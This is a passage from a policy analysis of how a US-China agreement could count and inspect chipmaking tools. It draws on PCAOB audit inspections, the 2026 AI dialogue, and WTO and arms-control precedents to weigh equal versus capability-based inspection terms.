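The second dispute, over accounting, went further. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies whose shares trade in the United States, wherever those firms are. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities had obstructed it for over a decade. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) traces the negotiations between the two sides back to a 2013 memorandum. Beijing argued that foreign regulators had no right to act on Chinese soil and that the audit files might contain state secrets. The concern about secrets had some basis, since the auditor of a national oil company sees a great deal of its business.

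In 2020, the year the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB declared in 2021 that China was obstructing it, which began the three-year count for more than 200 Chinese companies. Congress later cut the three years to two.

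China signed an agreement in August 2022. It gave the PCAOB three things:

- The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors could see complete audit files and keep what they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

The first term is the most useful for an agreement on toolmakers because it let the PCAOB choose what to inspect, whereas China itself chooses which nuclear facilities it offers to international inspectors. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, still called the agreement only a first step that her staff would have to test.

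China's securities regulator described the same deal differently. It began its announcement with reciprocity, saying that each country could inspect audit firms in the other. It added that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an American can choose any file and a Chinese official can hand it over. Inspectors of toolmakers could likewise choose a tool by its serial number and have a Chinese escort give them access to it.

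China has given no public sign of using its right to inspect American audit firms. It may have wanted the clause mainly to present the agreement as one between equals. It would have a practical reason to use such a right for chipmaking tools, because it would want to know what ASML and Applied Materials were shipping to everyone else.

The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They reviewed eight audits, including some of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. In December the board decided it had received complete access. In reports published in May 2023, it identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. A deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct.

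Beijing kept cooperating with the inspections after this embarrassing result, and also after the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in November 2023 because staff had cheated on training tests. This is encouraging, but the board was criticising private accountants, whereas an inspector who reported that Naura could not account for 12 machines would come close to accusing the Chinese government of breaking a treaty.

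The threat of a trading ban was probably the main reason Beijing changed its mind. The talks had gone on for about ten years without that threat, and China signed within two years of the law. The threat worked because Beijing wanted its companies to keep their access to American investors, and the clauses on reciprocity and official participation made it easier to give in. The PCAOB made no new finding of obstruction in the next two years. The ban remains in American law in case China closes the files again.

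No such threat would work on the four Chinese toolmakers themselves, since none of them has an American listing to lose.

### The companies that left first

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, Sinopec, a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, the insurer China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. Two state-owned airlines followed in January 2023. Didi, a ride-hailing company with detailed records of where Chinese people travel, had already left in June 2022 after Chinese regulators investigated its handling of data.

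The state-owned companies said they left because an American listing was costly and few of their shares traded there. The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted fewer sensitive companies subject to PCAOB inspection, though the stated reasons may be genuine. Leaving did not fully protect their old files, because the board insisted that it could still inspect audits from the years when they were listed.

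A toolmaker could not leave a treaty in this way, since the treaty would bind its government. But the government could move a sensitive project out of the toolmaker before declarations began. If SiCarrier had a half-built immersion machine, Shenzhen could transfer the engineers and parts to a city laboratory a month before the treaty was signed. SiCarrier's first declaration would then be accurate but would not reveal the machine.

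As a remedy modelled on the PCAOB's claim on old files, the agreement could require each company to declare every site where it had developed or assembled machines in the three years before the signing, and to name whoever took over the work. Inspectors would then at least know that the laboratory existed and that SiCarrier's engineers had gone there.

### Chinese officials in foreign factories

China, in turn, requires foreign food plants that want to export there to register with its customs authority, which can inspect them. Registration has become part of trade disputes, and in March 2025 China let the registrations of hundreds of American beef plants lapse.

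Drug factories are a closer parallel, because they have manufacturing secrets to protect. In March 2020 China's drug regulator suspended imports of the cancer drug Abraxane after Chinese officials inspected a contract manufacturer's plant in the United States and found faults. The company selling Abraxane accepted the inspection because it wanted to sell the drug in China.

Western toolmakers have also given Beijing commercial data. Two foreign companies that plan to merge need China's approval if they sell enough there, and their application must describe their market shares, main customers and main suppliers. In 2019 China approved KLA's purchase of Orbotech, an Israeli equipment maker, on condition that KLA keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms for five years. Applied Materials gave up its purchase of Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition tools, in March 2021, when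 China had still not approved it, and paid Kokusai's owner $154 million for the failed deal.

So American toolmakers are used to telling Chinese officials about their customers when a deal depends on it. A treaty declaration would require more, since it would cover individual machines and be repeated every year. It would also be compulsory, whereas Applied Materials could have withheld its data by dropping its bid for Kokusai, just as a drug company can keep inspectors out by giving up the Chinese market.

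Export licences give Beijing another source of information. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) explains that an individual licence covers a specific item for a single end user and lasts at most a year. Chinese officials therefore learn which foreign factory is getting which controlled material. In 2025 companies complained to the Financial Times that applications for rare-earth exports required customer lists and photographs of their production. China's rules also include a watch list, closely resembling the American Unverified List, for foreign buyers who do not cooperate when the commerce ministry tries to verify how they use Chinese goods.

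All of these visits and demands concern things the inspecting side already knows about. BIS looks for goods American companies have shipped, the PCAOB reads the files of known audits, and Chinese drug inspectors visit the plant named on an application. Their record is therefore a fair guide to how routine inspections of toolmakers might go, but one can infer little from it about whether China would open a laboratory it had never declared, or whether the United States would let Chinese officials into an Intel fab that makes military chips.

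The two governments could still use their existing powers for a small trial. IAPS suggests that checks on exported AI chips could also test methods for later AI agreements, and the same idea would work for chipmaking tools. American officers would check Applied Materials and Lam machines in Chinese fabs, while Chinese officers would check what Western toolmakers did with Chinese magnets. Each side would start from a reliable list, because its own companies had sold the goods. But neither list would include Chinese machines used in China, such as a Naura etching machine in a Beijing fab, because they were never exported.

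## Whether China would insist on equal terms

The United States and its allies could offer China anything from identical rules for both sides to rules that apply only to Chinese toolmakers. Beijing would almost certainly reject one-sided rules today, though it has signed unequal agreements when the reward was large enough. It has also refused to discuss common limits when it was the weaker party.

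### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Equality between states has been a principle of Chinese foreign policy since 1949, partly because of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which Britain and other powers took Chinese territory and exempted their citizens from Chinese law. Chinese schools still teach this history. If American inspectors could visit Naura's factory but Chinese inspectors could not visit Applied Materials, Chinese opponents of the agreement could easily compare it to those treaties.

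In its main official text on AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Article 48 of China's export control law allows the government to respond in kind if another country abuses export controls against China.

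Neither text rules out inspections, and China has accepted them in arms control. When it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, it said it supported effective verification but opposed any abuse of the right to verify, including espionage. During the negotiations it had tried to stop governments from using their own intelligence to demand an inspection. The rule would have applied equally to all governments, but the United States had much better satellites and sensors than China. Beijing would probably object for the same reason to a toolmaker agreement that let satellite images trigger a challenge inspection.

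Chinese scholars also raised equality when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, collected their views. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made reciprocity the first condition for cooperation. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk.

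These scholars do not speak for the government, and they were discussing incident reports and model testing rather than factories. Still, Cai's condition is about who writes the rules as well as what the rules require. If Washington, The Hague and Tokyo drafted one declaration form for everybody and invited China to sign, Beijing could still object even though the terms were equal. It made a similar objection in November, when the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in AI (China News Service, 2026).

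### What the AI dialogue has done

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round never took place, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the talks lapsed after Trump returned to office.

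After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the revived dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also spoke of writing American best practices and values into AI and then spreading them worldwide, which is close to what Cai had said China would not accept.

China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September as part of wider trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc described those controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted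 to reopen.

A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides formally set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording each government published. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the next exchange would come "by November", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said "in November". These differences are harmless in a dialogue, but an agreement on toolmakers would need one definition of a lithography machine that both governments accepted.

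*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so, would be a very simple form of declaration, though it would cover AI models rather than chipmaking machines.

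Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to a Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next round of the AI dialogue was still due that month, but neither government seems to have announced one since.

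The dialogue has produced an incident channel and some shared statements of principle, but neither side has publicly proposed counting machines or visiting factories. Both use the language of equality. The Chinese foreign ministry bases the dialogue on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) uses the phrase "fairness and reciprocity". An American president could therefore defend equal terms at home without using a Chinese slogan, although in Washington "reciprocity" usually refers to tariffs.

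### Where China accepted inequality and where it refused

| Case | What the rules asked of China | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined 1992 | Less than of most members | Accepted |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), joined 2001 | More than of other members | Accepted, for access to markets |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | The same reporting system, with flexibility for developing countries | Accepted |
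| "Phase One" trade deal with the United States, 2020 | Most of the new duties | Accepted under tariffs, and only partly carried out |
| Nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, 2020 and 2025 | To discuss limits on all three arsenals | Refused |

The terms on which China joined the WTO are the best evidence that Beijing can accept unequal treatment. For 12 years after China joined, other members could restrict a surge of Chinese imports more easily than a surge from anywhere else. For 15 years, they could use special methods in anti-dumping cases against Chinese goods. The WTO also reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, and a final time in the tenth. China supplied information to more than a dozen WTO bodies for these reviews, which no other member had to undergo.

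These reviews were a kind of one-sided declaration, and China cooperated grudgingly. American officials complained that it often refused to answer their questions in writing. When the United States used the special import rule to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres in 2009, China challenged the tariff and lost. In December 2016, the day after the main pricing rule expired, China began a case over the pricing rules.

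China accepted all this after 15 years of negotiations because membership was worth a great deal to it and the worst provisions had end dates. Its economy has since grown from about an eighth the size of America's to roughly two-thirds, so Washington would have to offer much more to get a similar bargain. In 2001 Washington was also offering to open markets, whereas it now restricts what Chinese chip companies can buy.

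In the trade deal of January 2020, China took on most of the new obligations, under pressure from American tariffs. To soften this, many of the deal's articles affirmed that existing American measures already provided equivalent treatment. The terms were therefore equal on paper, but only China had to change its laws. China bought less than 60% of the American exports it had committed to buy, though the pandemic was partly responsible. Negotiators could use similar wording in an agreement on toolmakers, but the shortfall is a reason not to rely on promises that one side made under pressure.

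China has been much less flexible about nuclear weapons. In June 2020 the United States wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia in Vienna, but China did not attend. The next month Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. China had about 320 warheads at the time, and the United States had about 5,800. In 2025 Trump again proposed that China join, and the ministry called the idea unreasonable and unrealistic.

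Identical inspections would also have affected the two countries differently. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still have enough to retaliate after an attack, but China's smaller force depended more on secrecy. SMEE is in a similar position, since a declaration would reveal more about its machines than the same declaration would reveal about ASML's.

Beijing may also have made this argument partly to avoid limits while it built more weapons. By 2025 it had about 600 warheads, nearly twice as many as in 2020, and its officials still said its arsenal was too small to discuss. They could make the same argument about Chinese lithography until it caught up. Good terms also would not guarantee that talks continued. In July 2024 China suspended separate arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

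In climate talks, the United States often wanted equal terms. The US Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries. At Copenhagen in 2009, China resisted international verification of its emissions policies and accepted only "consultations and analysis" that respected its sovereignty. In Paris six years later, it agreed to a common reporting system with flexibility for developing countries that need it. A toolmaker agreement could similarly use one form for everyone but give smaller companies longer to complete it.

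China has sought equal terms most consistently when the alternative was American rules. When it was weaker, it has asked for something closer to equal effect, meaning lighter duties for itself or heavier ones for the stronger side. There is little evidence that it has ever cared much about equal burden. For instance, it has given no public sign of using its right to inspect American audit firms. Beijing would probably care more about the wording of a toolmaker agreement, and about having a part in drafting it, than about whether each side received the same number of inspections.

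### Why identical rules could look unequal

Even if every toolmaker filed the same declaration, Chinese fabs would be unable to buy ASML's best machines, and American officials could use the names on Naura's form to choose new targets for sanctions. If the agreement also limited purchases of new machines, it would preserve a Western lead that export controls helped create.

Inspections could also help Washington enforce those controls. For example, an inspector in a Shanghai fab might find an ASML machine that matches its declared location and serial number but runs on Chinese replacement parts. The machine would comply with the agreement, but American officials would learn that the fab had found a way around their ban on servicing. They might then look for the supplier.

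China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip suggests how it might react to one-sided checks. Under American rules from January 2026, Chinese companies could buy the chip only if it passed through the United States for testing, and Washington took a share of the revenue. The Fudan University researchers wrote that accepting these conditions could look to Beijing like recognising American authority over supply chains. AsiaOne reported that by November Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" from China.

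Beijing also had other reasons to hold back from buying American chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), described a debate between security officials who distrust the chips and others who want the computing power. China also wants to create customers for its own chipmakers. The weak sales are therefore consistent with a dislike of one-sided inspection but do not prove it.

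Export controls would therefore probably come up in any negotiation about toolmakers, even though Greer kept them out of the September talks. They have not become easier to discuss since. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards.

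Congress may soon go further. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment comparable to American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies. At the end of November, Congress was still negotiating whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). The bill covers servicing as well as sales, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

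The servicing rules matter most for counting machines. Washington could offer China a reward by letting Western engineers maintain any machine that a fab had declared. This would give fabs a reason to declare their machines, and the engineers would confirm where those machines were. Tighter servicing rules would prevent that offer and leave fewer outsiders who had seen the machines recently.

### Companies that answer to other governments

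A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not bind the Netherlands or Japan, because a country has no duties under a treaty it has not accepted. American export law can stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from shipping machines that contain American technology, but it does not entitle Chinese inspectors to enter ASML's factory in Veldhoven or Tokyo Electron's plants in Japan.

A two-country agreement could still cover a few of ASML's operations. The company makes light sources in San Diego, where the US government could admit Chinese inspectors. Counting the light sources would give only a rough idea of how many lithography machines ASML was building, because many are replacements and ASML can also buy light sources from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier.

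The INF Treaty offers a better solution. The United States had based missiles, or planned to, in five European countries that were not parties to the treaty. In December 1987 it signed a separate agreement with all five that let Soviet inspectors visit the bases, including one at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands. Similarly, the United States and China could settle the main terms, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could then agree to inspections on their own soil. But the Dutch may be harder to persuade now than the European allies were in 1987. Those allies wanted the treaty and were hosting American weapons, whereas the new inspections would cover the technology of ASML, the Netherlands' most valuable company.

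The Dutch government is unlikely to sign whatever Washington negotiates. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not simply be told what to do" about the MATCH Act, according to Stan. Four days later five other EU countries backed the Dutch, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in reporting Western quarrels, but it was relaying POLITICO's reporting and quoted the officials directly. The European officials' complaint is much the same as Cai's.

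Dutch ministers have nonetheless tended to go along with American pressure in the end. The Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023, but introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since. Beijing would have reason to doubt that the Netherlands decides for itself, and might ask for the Netherlands to be a full party to the agreement, with duties Washington could not waive.

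Japan may be harder to bring in. Its relations with China worsened in late 2025 after its prime minister commented on a possible war over Taiwan, and in January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. Japan would also be responsible for compliance by Nikon and Canon, which make lithography machines. If it stayed out, Chinese officials could fairly object that AMEC had to declare its etching machines while Tokyo Electron, a much larger competitor, did not.

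### The case against equal terms

One objection is that equal terms would reward whichever side hides more. Journalists, courts and former employees might expose an undeclared machine at Lam Research, but they would have a harder time exposing one in Shenzhen, where Reuters found engineers working under false names. If both sides received the same number of inspections, the West would remain much more transparent than China.

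That is true, but the same inspections would probably reveal more in China. Suppose other sources would expose a hidden stock of machines 50% of the time in the West and 10% of the time in China, and that inspectors, working independently of those sources, would find it 30% of the time in either place. The total chance of detection is then:

West: 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%

China: 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%

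In this invented example, inspections raise the chance of detecting hidden machines by 27 percentage points in China and only 15 in the West, though China remains harder to check. Inspectors might well do worse in China, and if they found hidden machines there only 10% of the time, they would add 9 points. The objection is strongest if Washington relaxed export controls in return for a declaration it could not check. Washington could reduce that risk by relaxing the controls in stages, as inspectors confirmed each part of the declaration.

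Western companies would also risk exposing more technology. Equal access to SMEE and ASML would let Chinese specialists into the only factory that makes EUV machines, while Western specialists would learn little. Managed access and inspectors from third countries would reduce this risk but not remove it, so ASML could reasonably ask for tighter limits on what inspectors may see of machines that have no equivalent elsewhere. SMEE could invoke the same limits if it ever built such a machine.

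A third criticism is that equal terms exaggerate the importance of Chinese toolmakers. Their share of the lithography market is tiny, so China would be trading a declaration of a few lithography machines for one covering hundreds. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition, but still far behind their Western competitors.

The most valuable thing China can offer is access to its fabs. Most of the lithography machines that ASML sold in 2024 went to China, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to check where they are now. China therefore has much more to bargain with than its toolmakers' sales alone would give it, and those sales are growing. Agreeing on rules for Chinese-made lithography machines would also be easier while there are only a few to count.

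### Three possible arrangements

Negotiators could write identical rules for every toolmaker, tie the rules to what a machine can do, or impose stricter rules on one side.

| Arrangement | Example | Equality it provides | Beijing's likely view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Every toolmaker files the full form and hosts four visits a year | Equal terms, and equal burden if each side has the same number of companies | Easiest to defend in public | Treats a firm with five machines like one with hundreds |
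| Rules triggered by capability | One visit for every ten advanced machines built, whoever builds them | Equal terms only | Acceptable if China helps to set the threshold | Each side will try to set the threshold to suit itself |
| Stricter rules for one side | Extra inspections in China for ten years | None | Unacceptable without a large reward | Resentment and grudging compliance |

If each of the eight companies received four visits a year, each side would host 16. Although identical rules like these seem simplest, China would host more visits than the West once the agreement covered its smaller toolmakers. Inspectors would also spend as much time at a firm making older types of etching machine as at ASML.

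Under a capability rule, companies that make more advanced machines would host more inspections. If the rule required one visit for every ten machines, rounded up, ASML would host 18 based on its 2024 sales of 129 immersion and 44 EUV machines. A Chinese company that built five immersion machines would host one. If Chinese output rose to 60 machines a year, the number of visits in China would rise to six, and the agreement would not have to be renegotiated.

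This arrangement fits China's past behaviour fairly well. The terms would be equal, since no clause would name a Chinese company. ASML would make most of the declarations at first, which is similar to Beijing's position that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should disarm first. Washington would benefit because China would accept the rules before its toolmakers had many advanced machines to report. ASML and the Dutch government would have the strongest reasons to object, and would probably want compensation, such as an assurance that ASML could keep selling and servicing declared machines.

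Stricter rules for China would probably reveal more, if Beijing carried them out in good faith. The WTO bargain suggests that China might agree if the extra obligations had an end date and the reward was large, such as taking SMEE, Naura and SiCarrier off the Entity List. The MATCH Act's supporters want to restrict China's toolmaking further, so they would be very unlikely to vote for such a reward. Stricter rules for the West would be just as hard to pass in Washington, and they would leave Chinese toolmakers' output uncounted in the years when it was growing fastest.

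A capability rule could still be unfair in practice. Washington might propose a threshold just below SMEE's newest machine, or Beijing might propose one just above it, and either could defend its choice on technical grounds. The parties could reduce the temptation to set thresholds this way by agreeing in advance to cover any machine that can print the critical layers of an AI chip, and by having experts from both sides jointly test new models against that standard. They would have to revise the standard as fabs learned to print finer patterns with older machines, and each revision would renew the dispute over whose machines it was meant to cover.
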